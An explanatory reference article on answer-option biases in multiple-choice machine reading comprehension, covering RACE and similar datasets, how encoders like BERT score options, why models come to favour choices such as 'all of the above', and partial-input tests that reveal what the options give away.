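# Answer-option biases in machine reading comprehension: why models favour choices such as "all of the above"

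## How multiple-choice reading tests work and how models choose an option

A multiple-choice reading test consists of a passage, a question about it and a short list of candidate answers, called options, exactly one of which is correct. The wrong options are called distractors. Schools give these tests to pupils, and researchers in natural language processing use them to measure how well computer programs understand text, a task called machine reading comprehension. The format suits research because marking needs no judgement and because the correct option need not be copied from the passage, so a question can ask for a summary or an inference. But people write the options, and the wording has regularities of its own. A model may come to prefer options with certain features whatever the passage and question are, a tendency called answer-option bias. How such a preference could develop depends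 partly on which pieces of text the model receives when it scores an option.

Performance is usually measured by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the accuracy of uniform guessing, which is 25% with four options, 33.3% with three and 50% with two. Scores from tests with different numbers of options therefore need a correction before they can be compared. *Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, 2026), a study of small models that choose from fixed lists, uses (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the score and c the chance level. On that scale, 62.5% on a four-option test and 75% on a two-option test both equal 0.5, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

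### RACE and related datasets

Much of the work on answer-option bias uses RACE (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), a dataset assembled from English examinations for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. It has 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, each with four options. A typical passage has about 320 words and a typical option about five. Teachers wrote the questions, some as ordinary questions and some as sentences with a gap to fill. The middle-school part (RACE-M) is easier than the high-school part (RACE-H).

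In one passage, a girl named Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she cannot afford the postage. She later admits that she had already learned the news from signs on the envelope. The question asks why she handed the letter back. The correct option is that she already knew what the letter contained, but one distractor repeats her excuse about money, and a reader who stops at the first matching sentence will choose it. In a sample of 500 questions from the dataset, crowd workers labelled 59.2% as requiring reasoning over one or several sentences and only 15.8% as directly matching the wording of the passage.

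Lai and colleagues built RACE from three public websites and kept fewer than one in five of the questions. They removed questions that did not have exactly four options, questions that relied on images or tables, and duplicated articles. None of these filters removed options that refer to other options, and RACE contains a number of them. A combined option, such as "all of the above" or "A, B and C", refers to other options and asserts several of them.

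The best program that Lai and colleagues tested scored 44.1%, and crowd workers scored 73.3%. The paper's human ceiling of 94.5% is the share of sampled questions that the researchers judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer, not a score that anyone achieved on the test.

Like RACE, DREAM (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) comes from English examinations for Chinese learners. It has 10,197 questions about 6,444 dialogues. Each question has three options, and where an exam offered more, the researchers dropped surplus wrong options at random. MCTest (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) has 660 short fictional stories, with four options per question. MCScript (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018) has 13,939 two-option questions about everyday activities such as planting a tree, and 27.4% of them require common knowledge that the story does not supply.

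RACE is still in use in 2026, often as one test among several. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which averaged 74.3% on RACE-M and 69.5% on RACE-H. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) uses RACE to compare prompt styles. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use its items to study how evaluators extract an answer from a model.

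### Scoring one option at a time

BERT, a language model from 2018, is an encoder, which means it turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not write replies. Its makers first trained it on large amounts of ordinary text. To prepare it for a reading test, researchers train it further on questions with known answers, which is called fine-tuning. *BERT* (2018) describes this method for a test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a sentence. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, applied the same method to RACE with BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

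A question with four options becomes four separate inputs. Each input contains the passage, the question and one option, with a special marker at the front. The encoder processes the whole sequence and produces, at the position of that marker, a vector C that stands for everything in the input. A learned weight vector W then turns C into a single number, the option's score:

S = WC

The model multiplies each entry of C by the matching entry of W and adds the products to get the score S. It does this once for each of the four options and picks the one with the highest score. Lin and colleagues' models, fine-tuned this way, answered between 61% and 85% of the RACE test questions correctly, and RoBERTa-large scored highest.

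The encoder and W are the same for every option. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) notes that the number of options can therefore differ between training and use. A researcher can add a fifth option, or even a thousandth, and the model will score it in the same way.

Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called the softmax converts them to probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

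p(j) = exp(S(j)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + exp(S(3)) + exp(S(4))]

Take an invented example. A notice says that pupils can borrow books, use a computer and join a reading club at the school library. The question is what pupils can do there, and the model gives the four options these (also invented) scores:

| Option | Score S | exp(S) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. borrow books | 1.0 | 2.72 | 21% |
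| B. use a computer | 0.5 | 1.65 | 13% |
| C. join a reading club | 0.0 | 1.00 | 8% |
| D. all of the above | 2.0 | 7.39 | 58% |

The model picks D, which is correct. The softmax ranks the options in the same order as their scores, so the choice would be the same without it. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores would not change them.

The softmax matters mainly in training. The usual penalty for a question is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct option, here −ln 0.58, or about 0.55. To reduce it, training raises the score of D in proportion to 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 and lowers the other three scores in proportion to their own probabilities, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. The options therefore compete during fine-tuning, but only through their scores after the encoder has finished reading, since no option's text enters another option's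 input.

A model can judge most options without seeing the others. It can check the notice, for example, to see whether pupils can borrow books. But the meaning of "all of the above" depends on the other three options, and the model's input contains only the notice, the question and the words "all of the above".

Suppose the teacher now changes B to "rent a bicycle" and C to "watch films", neither of which the notice mentions. A becomes the correct answer and D becomes false. A sensible model will lower the scores of B and C, say to −1.5 and −2.0. But the input for D is unchanged, so its score has to stay at 2.0. The model still picks D, and D's probability rises from 58% to 71% because B and C now have lower scores.

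The score of a combined option can still reflect the passage. "All of the above" is a better guess when a notice lists several services than when it lists one, and a model could legitimately pick up on that. But the model cannot check the guess against the other options in the question. All the models in which Lin and colleagues found a preference for combined options worked this way.

Some researchers saw the lack of comparison between options as a defect early on, mainly because people often answer by elimination. *Option Comparison Network for Multiple-choice Reading Comprehension* (2019) describes a model that encodes each option separately, then compares the options with one another word by word. *DCMN+* (2019) compares every pair of options and blends the result into each option's vector. In networks like these, the score of "all of the above" can, at least in principle, change when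 the other options change.

### Reading the options together

The alternative is to put all the options into one input. Stekel trained encoders that take the instructions, the text and every option as one sequence, with a marker before each option from which the model computes that option's score. The options can then influence one another's vectors. UniMC, an earlier model that Stekel describes, also processes everything in one pass but blocks the connections between options, so each option remains as isolated as in BERT's method.

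In Stekel's comparison of small models (32 million parameters) trained with roughly equal compute, scoring options separately worked better than reading them jointly, averaging 0.245 against 0.217 on the chance-corrected scale over 37 benchmarks. The advantage appeared only when the models started from a checkpoint already trained to score pairs of texts, not from a plain encoder. Because the average covers many kinds of decision, it is weak evidence about combined options, where the missing text of the other options matters most. Reordering the options cannot change the answer under separate scoring, but it changed between 12% and 23% of the answers of Stekel's released joint models. Separate scoring takes more computation, since the encoder has to process the passage again for every option.

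Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually get the passage, question and four lettered options in a single prompt. They do not need fine-tuning on the test. The evaluator either lets the model write an answer and looks for a letter in it, or takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) uses the written letter on RACE, and Ok and Lee use the probabilities.

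An evaluator who compares only the probabilities of the permitted answers will always get a ranking, even when the model was about to write something else. Guo and colleagues produced an extreme case with RACE-H items. They quoted an item, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer it correctly, choosing from five numbers. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable next token of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was an answer letter, and the five numbers together typically held about a quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of the probability. The scoring program still returned a forecast. Ordinary reading tests also need a check of how much of the total probability falls on the answer letters.

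The order of the prompt also affects accuracy. Most large language models process text from left to right, so their representation of each token can depend only on the tokens before it. Ok and Lee moved the passage from the beginning of the prompt to the end, after the options. Average accuracy fell from 74.3% to 49.6% on RACE-M and from 69.5% to 48.8% on RACE-H, because the model had built its representations of the options before it reached the passage. Encoders such as BERT, which use text in both directions, showed almost no difference.

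By the same logic, a model can use the three earlier options when it reads "all of the above" in last place, but it reads "A, B and C" in first place before it reaches the options that phrase refers to. In either case, it has the complete list when it picks a letter, which a fine-tuned BERT never does.

Some evaluations of language models don't include that list. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests newly trained models on nine benchmarks, including RACE. It computes the likelihood the model assigns to the text of each candidate answer, given the context, and selects the most likely one. If the context leaves out the other options, "all of the above" again refers to text the model has never received.

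## What an answer-option bias is and how a model learns one

A fine-tuned BERT scores "all of the above" without seeing the options above it, so the words of the option itself can carry a lot of weight. The feature behind an answer-option bias might be length, a word such as "always", or a reference to other options. To define the bias exactly, take an option o and average its score over many passages and questions that have nothing to do with it:

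b(o) = average of S(passage, question, o) over unrelated passages and questions

Nothing in those passages favours one option over another, so differences in b come from the options. If b is consistently higher for options that share a feature, the model is biased towards that feature. Lin and colleagues used the same idea when they inserted irrelevant options into questions, but they counted how often the model chose an option instead of averaging the option's score.

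The word "bias" could also describe a dataset or a single mistake, both of which differ from a preference in a model. Suppose the longest option is correct in 40% of a dataset's four-option questions, where chance would give 25%. This regularity exists in the dataset whether or not a model trains on it. A model trained on the dataset may learn to score long options higher, which is a preference in the model. On a particular question, that preference may then outweigh what the passage supports and lead to a wrong answer.

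None of these guarantees the others. A model can fail to learn a regularity, and it can have preferences that the dataset didn't cause. Lin and colleagues found that language models favoured some options before any fine-tuning on RACE. A preference for long options produces correct answers whenever the longest option is correct. It therefore raises the score on a test with the same regularity as the training data, so high accuracy is no evidence against it. A wrong answer doesn't prove the preference either, because models also misread passages. To show that the preference caused an answer, a researcher has to change the input, for example by swapping in an unrelated passage, and check whether the model still picks the same option.

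### Position, keywords and memorised questions

Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as A, regardless of the text there. Shuffling the options distinguishes it from answer-option bias, because a position preference stays with the letter while an answer-option bias moves with the text. Only a model that reads all the options together can have a position bias, since scoring each option separately ignores their order.

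The wording of a combined option fixes its position in the list. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end, and "A, B and C" has to be option D. On these questions, a model that picks D too often will make the same mistakes as one that picks combined options too often. To separate the two biases by shuffling the options, a researcher would also have to reword the combined option so that it still made sense, perhaps as "all of these".

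An option's position can also be linked to where its source text appears in the passage. In *EMBRACE*, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) audited the high-school test set of RACE by hand and marked the text that each option was based on in 1,181 questions. The text for option A was most often in the first 30% of the passage, and the text for option D near the end. A program that writes new questions could copy this pattern and score well on automatic measures without taking the question into account.

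Keyword matching means choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage, such as Alice's excuse about money in the RACE story. It is a shortcut, because it uses a cue that predicts the correct option without the skill the test should measure. It is not an answer-option bias, because it depends on the passage. If a researcher removes the passage, a model can no longer match keywords, but it can still favour long options.

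A model may also have seen the test question during training and recall its answer. That memory helps only with that question, whereas a bias extends to options the model has never seen. Lin and colleagues drew their irrelevant options from both the training set and the test set of RACE, and the two groups attracted the models about equally. Some training-set options attracted BERT-large and ALBERT-large more strongly, so memory may have contributed in those two models.

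### A hard case: cautious wording

"Exercise sometimes helps" is true whenever "exercise always helps" is true, and in many other situations. Cautious statements are therefore more often true than sweeping ones. A model that favours them has learned something correct about language, so it may seem harsh to call this preference a bias.

This preference is a bias under the definition above because it persists where the passage gives no reason for it, regardless of where it came from. A statement can also be true without answering the question. "May meet with difficulties sometimes", an option from RACE, is true of almost everyone, but it doesn't explain why Alice handed her letter back. A model that picks it is relying on the option's wording over the passage.

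A model might favour cautious options only to break ties, when the passage leaves two options open. It would still have a bias in the strict sense, because its average score b would be slightly higher for cautious options. But whether a bias does harm depends on its size, and this one is small next to the effect of the passage. A sensible reader might guess in the same way.

There is some evidence that models favour cautious wording. Lin and colleagues list 20 irrelevant options that models often chose, at most three of which are combined options. The list includes cautious statements, such as the one about difficulties and "Not all of it can be avoided", but also incautious advice to go out and make mistakes on purpose. Lin and colleagues did not compare cautious and sweeping versions of the same option, so it is unclear whether the cautious wording is why models chose them.

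Examiners have long known that a question's wording can hint at its answer. For this reason, the NBME (2003), which writes examinations for American doctors, warns against using "may" and "could be" in true/false questions. It also rules out vague terms such as "usually" and "frequently".

### Why human-written options carry regularities

A teacher who wants to avoid complaints about a correct option will tend to add qualifications, which make it longer and more careful. Distractors need less care, and a quick way to make a statement false is to add "always" or "never". A pupil or a model can use these patterns to guess the answer.

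Researchers on educational testing have collected rules against answer options that hint at the right choice. In *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. They advise question writers to keep options about equal in length, avoid "all of the above" and use "none of the above" with care. Their list of clues to the right answer includes absolute words (always, never, completely, absolutely), options that echo the wording of the question, and distractors too absurd for anyone to choose. An older list, which Haladyna and Downing drew from 46 textbooks in 1989, includes a rule against all combined options, including "A and D" and "A, B, and C". That list survives in Nova Southeastern University's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice*.

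Test-wiseness is the skill of using such clues to score higher than one's knowledge warrants. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) describes one strategy, which is to look for an "umbrella term", the option that covers every other option the pupil knows to be correct. A combined option such as "all of the above" is the clearest example. The usual objection to it, given in UConn's *Writing Effective Multiple Choice Questions*, is that a pupil who recognises two correct options can infer "all of the above" without looking at the third. "None of the above" has the opposite weakness, since one correct option is enough to rule it out.

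A pupil still needs this partial knowledge to judge some of the options, but a model with an answer-option bias can choose without it. Students may not find "all of the above" easy, either. Huang and Trevisan, in *The Impact of the “all-of-the-above” Option*, gave university students three versions of a test with ten specially constructed questions. When "all of the above" was correct, the questions were harder for students at every level of ability. Ten questions are too few to settle the matter, but the result is evidence against the assumption that people can easily tell when the option is correct.

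Many teachers break the rules anyway. DiBattista and Kurzawa (2011), in *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests*, surveyed 116 instructors at a Canadian university, and only 33% had taken a formal course that covered how to construct tests. Most of the others relied on personal experience. *The Effective Use of Negative Stems and "All of the Above"*, a study of 545 questions from college science courses, reports that the rule against "all of the above" is among the most commonly broken. It also describes the evidence behind some of the rules as scant or inconsistent.

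RACE's questions, which were written by teachers, have flaws similar to those these studies found at universities. Zyrianova and colleagues found overlapping options in 283 of the 3,424 questions they checked for errors, about 8%. Another 55 had inconsistent options. The researchers treated a question as faulty if three options named one kind of thing and the fourth named another, because a pupil might spot the odd one out without reading the text.

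The most important statistic for combined options is how often they are correct. If "all of the above" were correct in a quarter of the four-option questions that contain it, choosing it blindly would do no better than chance. A search found no published count, either for RACE or for school examinations generally. Zyrianova and colleagues recognise combined options as a type, which they call complex alternatives, but their figure for overlapping options doesn't give this count, because options can overlap without referring to each other. RACE is public, so anyone could make the count by searching its options for the relevant phrases.

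### How common the options are in large text collections

Question writers cannot see some regularities. Zotos and colleagues asked whether correct options are about more commonly discussed things than distractors are. For example, a question might have the options Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, and far more text exists about Paris than about the other two.

They measured this by joining a question's options, without the question, into one search query and retrieving the five closest passages from a text collection. They then used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to assign each passage to the option it most resembled. An option with three of the five passages has a prevalence of 60%. Including the question would have pulled in passages about the correct answer, so the measure would no longer have isolated the options.

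With Wikipedia as the collection, always choosing the most prevalent option beat chance on all four sets of human-written questions:

| Question set | Chance level | Most prevalent option | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, three options | 33.3% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Biopsychology, four options | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| Immunopharmacology, four options | 25.0% | 27.4% | 2.4 |
| School science (SciQ), four options | 25.0% | 34.0% | 9.0 |

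The gains are small and depend on the collection. There was no consistent difference between correct options and distractors in BEIR, a larger and more varied collection that includes news articles and forum threads. People don't seem to use the cue. When 106 participants saw only the options and guessed which term most people would recognise, their choices were unrelated to prevalence or tended slightly towards the less prevalent terms.

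Zotos and colleagues worry that language models, which learn from similar text, have a built-in advantage on such questions. Their study establishes a regularity in the questions, but they did not test whether any model uses prevalence to choose an answer. The questions also test factual knowledge, with technical terms as options. A reading test with options such as "she already knew what the letter said" offers much less to look up.

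### A toy calculation for combined options

Training turns a regularity into a preference. The calculation below uses scores invented for this reference to illustrate how this could happen for combined options, even in a model that reads every other option perfectly.

Each question has three ordinary options and "all of the above". The model gives an ordinary option a score of 3 if the passage supports it and 0 if not. It scores "all of the above" without access to the other options, so we assume it gives this option the same score, c, every time. The passage supports all three ordinary options when "all of the above" is correct, and exactly one when it is wrong.

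For the softmax, exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1. Write x for exp(c). The probability of "all of the above" is then

when it is correct: x / (x + 3 × 20.1) = x / (x + 60.3)

when it is wrong: x / (x + 20.1 + 1 + 1) = x / (x + 22.1)

As in the library example, training pushes c up by 1 minus the first probability, or 60.3 / (x + 60.3), on questions of the first kind, and down by the second probability, x / (x + 22.1), on questions of the second kind. If "all of the above" is correct in a share q of the questions, the average penalty (the cross-entropy loss) is lowest where the pushes balance:

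q × 60.3 / (x + 60.3) = (1 − q) × x / (x + 22.1)

When q = 0.5, the two halves cancel, and multiplying out gives 60.3x + 60.3 × 22.1 = x² + 60.3x. The 60.3x terms cancel, leaving x² ≈ 1,330, so x ≈ 36.5 and c = ln 36.5 ≈ 3.6.

That is higher than the 3 a supported option gets. The model now picks "all of the above" whenever it is an option. Even when the passage supports only one ordinary option, "all of the above" gets 62% of the probability and the correct option gets 34%.

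Setting c to 3, so that x = 20.1, shows how large q must be for the preference to take over. The upward push is then 60.3 / 80.3 = 0.75 and the downward push is 20.1 / 42.2 = 0.476. They balance when 0.75q = 0.476(1 − q), which gives q = 0.476 / 1.226, or about 39%. Once "all of the above" is correct more often than that, the model prefers it to an option that the passage plainly supports.

| Share of questions where "all of the above" is correct | Best c | The model picks | Accuracy on these questions |
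|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2 | a supported ordinary option | 75% |
| 45% | 3.3 | "all of the above" | 45% |
| 50% | 3.6 | "all of the above" | 50% |
| 75% | 5.0 | "all of the above" | 75% |

In the 45% row, training makes the model choose "all of the above" every time, even though it would get 55% of these questions right if it never chose that option. This happens because training minimises the loss, not the number of wrong answers. When "all of the above" is correct, it competes with three options that each score 3, so those questions push c up especially strongly.

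The threshold hardly depends on the invented scores. If supported options score 5 instead of 3, the threshold rises from 39% to just under 40%, and no higher score takes it past 40%. The assumption that c is constant matters much more, because a real encoder can raise the score of "all of the above" when a passage lists several things and lower it when the passage mentions one, which would weaken the effect. Without a count for RACE, nobody can tell which row of the table is closest to RACE.

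The calculation does fit how models behave when the option is irrelevant. If a model gives the words "all of the above" a score of 3.6 in every question, it will choose them over a supported answer with a score of 3, even where the phrase makes no sense. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models chose combined options more often than any other kind of irrelevant option.

### Why models learn shortcuts early

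In the toy calculation, the model can't do any better because part of the text it needs is missing. But models also learn shortcuts when the passage contains everything they need. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that built RACE) investigated the reasons in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021).

One study used SQuAD, a dataset in which the model answers by selecting a span of text from the passage, to make two versions of each question. The hard version required the model to recognise a paraphrase, while the shortcut version could also be solved with a simpler method. In one set of 7,072 pairs, that method was matching the question word. For example, a passage might mention two singers, Beyoncé and Lisa, and the question might ask who received a certain honour, in different words from the passage. Deleting the sentence about Lisa leaves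 only one person's name, so a model can answer any "who" question by finding that name.

In the second set, of 8,514 pairs, the shortcut was to look for words that the question shares with the passage. The hard version contained the answer sentence only as a paraphrase, which the researchers made by machine-translating the original into German, then Chinese, then back into English. The shortcut version also contained the original sentence. The procedure was imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, 76 of 80 questions had an answer, and 30 of the 36 answerable hard versions needed the paraphrase.

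Because the two versions were so similar, Lai, Zhang and colleagues could change the share of shortcut questions in training from 0% to 90% and keep nearly everything else fixed. They trained BERT and BiDAF, an older and simpler reading model, five times at each setting. They measured performance with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. On the question-word set, BiDAF scored 69% on hard questions after training on hard questions alone and 55% after training with 90% shortcut questions. Its score on shortcut questions barely changed. BERT scored higher overall but showed the same decline on hard questions. Since the researchers set the shares themselves, this is good evidence that a high proportion of shortcut questions causes the decline.

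The shortcuts were also easier to learn. BERT reached 90% on its training questions after 250 steps when trained on shortcut versions of the question-word set, and after 350 steps when trained on the hard versions. When the researchers masked part of its last layer, 96 hidden units (the numbers that make up each vector) were enough to reach 91% on shortcut questions, but hard questions required 384.

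In mixed training, the models improved on shortcut questions first. With 10% shortcuts, BiDAF's gap between shortcut and paraphrase questions peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as it got better at paraphrases. With 90% shortcuts, it reached about 85% on shortcut questions and then made little progress on paraphrase questions. Lai, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the few questions left unsolved provided too little training signal to change the model. This is consistent with how the loss works, since a question the model already answers with high probability produces almost no gradient. However, they inferred the explanation from the learning curves and did not test it separately.

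SQuAD has no answer options, and both tricks use the question and the passage together, so the results apply to answer-option bias only by analogy. If anything, a combined option such as "all of the above" should be easier to learn, because its wording is nearly the same every time and the model doesn't have to compare it with anything.

Models seem to acquire most of their option preferences when fine-tuning changes the encoder. Lin and colleagues measured how strongly three models favoured 1,000 irrelevant options before and after fine-tuning on RACE, and found that the two sets of preferences were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02 to −0.01). When they trained only the final weights W and left the encoder unchanged, the resulting preferences correlated only weakly with those of the fully trained models (0.07 to 0.23).

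## Removing the passage or the question to see what the options give away

If the wording of the options helps to predict the answer, a model should get some questions right without reading the passage. A partial-input test checks this by withholding the passage, the question or both. In the strictest version, the model sees only the options, and the share of questions it answers correctly is its options-only accuracy. On a four-option test, accuracy reliably above 25%, the rate expected from guessing, has to come from the options or from what the model already knows.

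### How the test works

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, for example the options.
2. Delete the rest from every question, in both the training set and the test set.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

Step 3 matters because a model trained only on complete questions may do badly without the passage simply because the format is unfamiliar. A new model trained without passages can learn whatever cues remain, so its score is evidence about the dataset. Deleting the passage only at test time shows how an existing model performs without it. Researchers can also delete the passage only in training and restore it for the test, which measures how much of what a model learns from incomplete questions still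 works on complete ones.

These designs can give very different scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, 2026) compared them using RoBERTa and MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so chance is 33.3%. The researchers deleted all the nouns instead of a whole sentence.

| Where the nouns are missing | Accuracy |
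|---|---|
| Nowhere | 87.8% |
| Test only | 72.8% |
| Training and test | 77.7% |
| Training only | 85.8% |

Deleting the nouns only at test time understated what a model could get from the remaining words by about five points.

Researchers usually test large language models without retraining them. The nearest substitute for retraining is to put reduced examples in the prompt, but when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this with two open models, five examples without nouns worked no better than five complete ones. Incomplete input can also push a language model towards a single answer. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, gave its most common answer to 63% of complete MNLI items and 96% of those without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the correction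 raised the share of above-chance performance that remained without nouns from 22% to 49%. A model can therefore score low before correction even when the incomplete input contains a good deal of usable information.

### What BERT learned from incomplete questions

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the third design. They fine-tuned BERT-large (340 million parameters) on five families of reading tests: RACE, DREAM, MCTest, MCScript and MCScript2.0, in which about half the questions need common knowledge. In some runs they removed the passage, the question or both from the training data, and in others they shuffled the words instead. The test questions were always complete.

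| Training data | RACE-M | RACE-H | MCScript | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.6% | 64.7% | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Passage shuffled | 63.2% | 56.6% | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| No question | 57.7% | 57.8% | 84.5% | 62.2% |
| No passage | 48.1% | 51.5% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Neither passage nor question | 41.9% | 45.3% | 72.5% | 41.5% |
| (Always choose the longest option) | 29.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% | 34.3% |
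| (Chance) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

On RACE-H, BERT reached 45.3% after fine-tuning on options alone. That is 20.3 points above chance, about half the gain it made with complete training data (39.7 points). Always choosing the longest option beats chance by only 4.2 points, so unless BERT uses length much more effectively than this rule does, most of its gain must come from other cues. These could include absolute words, careful phrasing, references to other options, or whether an option describes something likely to be true. The total doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each cue, including combined options such as "all of the above".

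The passage and question were restored for the test, so the 45.3% is also not a strict options-only accuracy. BERT's pretraining may have helped it link some options to the passage, but the unfamiliar extra text could equally have lowered its accuracy. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) gives a stricter figure by removing the same parts in training and testing. The paper used ELECTRA, another encoder, and RACE++, an enlarged version of RACE. The model scored 41.8% from the options alone (almost 17 points above chance), 57.3% from the question and options, 68.2% from the passage and options, and 85.0% from everything.

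MCScript's options give away even more. BERT, trained without the passages or questions, answered 72.5% of the dataset's two-option questions correctly. That is 0.45 on the chance-corrected scale, compared with 0.27 for RACE-H. This is partly by design, since many of MCScript's questions rely on common knowledge.

BERT scores lower on RACE-H than on RACE-M when it trains on complete questions, but it scored higher on RACE-H when it trained without the passage. RACE-H has more than twice as many training questions and slightly longer options, which may give a model more wording to learn from. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation. On DREAM, removing the question from training lowered accuracy by less than a point, which suggests that BERT was mostly choosing the option that best fitted the dialogue, regardless of the question. Oddly, shuffling the question's words lowered accuracy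 much more than removing the question did (to 50.5%, against 62.2%).

### Distractors made of scrambled words

Si and colleagues also trained BERT on complete questions and then altered the distractors in the test. In one attack, they replaced each distractor with the scrambled words of a random sentence from the passage. For example, in a question about why Jenny stays at home, the correct option is that she doesn't have a job, and one distractor becomes jumbled words from a sentence about her husband being tired after work. A person should have no trouble with this, but BERT's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 43.3% on RACE-H. On MCScript it fell from 87.7% to 14.5%, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

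Another attack added a scrambled passage sentence to each distractor. Si and colleagues traced its effect on one MCScript2.0 question by starting with an empty distractor and adding the scrambled words one at a time. The probability BERT gave the correct option fell from 89% to 10%. Adding the word "number" lowered it from 79% to 46%, possibly because the question mentioned a sum of money.

The most likely explanation is keyword matching rather than an answer-option bias, because the scrambled distractors share so many words with the passage. Length may also have played a part, because a whole sentence is usually longer than the option it replaces, and a model that prefers long options would tend to choose it. Si and colleagues concluded that length was not the main cause, but across their attacks accuracy tended to fall more where the distractors grew longer (a correlation of −0.43), so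 their results don't rule out a preference for long options.

### World knowledge as a rival explanation

A model that answers correctly without the passage may be using general knowledge rather than the wording of the options. One RACE++ question asks what Google is mainly used for, and anyone who has used it will choose "searching for information". Another asks for the name of Mina's sister, and a reader who knows that David is usually a man's name can rule out one option. Liusie and colleagues call this "world knowledge" and argue that it explains much of their no-passage model's performance.

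Their best evidence comes from testing models trained on RACE++ on two other datasets without retraining. CosmosQA asks common-sense questions about short texts, and ReClor tests logical reasoning at graduate-student level.

| What the model saw | RACE++ | CosmosQA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 41.8% | 21.4% | 34.0% |
| Question and options | 57.3% | 54.0% | 34.8% |
| Everything | 85.0% | 70.1% | 48.6% |

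Different people wrote CosmosQA and RACE++, so CosmosQA is unlikely to share the wording habits of the Chinese examiners behind RACE++. The model given the question and options still scored 54.0% on CosmosQA, almost as high as on RACE++, which fits the idea that it was using knowledge. The options-only model scored below chance, so the preferences it had learned from RACE++ were useless or slightly harmful on CosmosQA.

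On ReClor, by contrast, seeing the question added less than a point, so nearly everything that carried over from RACE++ was in the options. Liusie and colleagues did not investigate what had carried over. The results suggest that a no-passage score mixes knowledge with option cues, in proportions that differ between datasets.

To find the individual questions that a model can answer without the passage, Liusie and colleagues used the effective number of options:

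N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j) log₂ p(j)

Here p(j) is the probability the no-passage model gives to option j, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. N is 4 if the model gives each of the four options 25%, 2 if it gives two of them 50% each, and 1 if it gives one of them 100%.

Three graduate students then answered the 100 questions with the lowest N and the 100 with the highest, without seeing the passages. They got 92% of the low group right and 32% of the high group. People can also answer the questions that are easy for the model, although the two groups are the extremes of the dataset and the students probably knew more than the pupils who sit the exams.

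The students may also have used clues in the wording, so the human results don't prove that they relied only on knowledge. One of the low-N questions asks what children with low self-control are more likely to do. Three options describe good outcomes, such as becoming wealthy, and the fourth is to "adopt negative behaviors". A test-wise student could pick the odd one out without knowing anything about self-control. ELECTRA scored each option separately, so it could not compare them and must have used either the link between the question and the option or the option's own wording.

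Professionally written exams have the same weakness. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* reports 2023 results for a model that answered Cambridge English exams without seeing the passages. The exams covered four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced), and the model's accuracy was between 49% and 51% at every level. With the passage, accuracy ranged from 90.4% at B1 to 56.9% at C1. The passage added only 5.5 points at C1, so the model's score on that exam was a very poor measure of its reading.

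### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

A partial-input test can also fail to find a shortcut that exists. Feng and colleagues showed this by planting one in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like MNLI. They added a meaningless code word to each sentence. If the first sentence had code word A, then B in the second meant that the first sentence implied the second, F meant a contradiction and D meant neither. The other code words worked the same way, so each one appeared with all three answers. A single code word therefore doesn't help a model predict the answer, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

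They also found a natural example. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence of each original SNLI pair scored 70.1%. When it also saw the last noun of the first sentence, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the second sentence said that a boy was crying and the extra noun was "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but the most similar training examples paired people smiling at a camera with sentences about crying.

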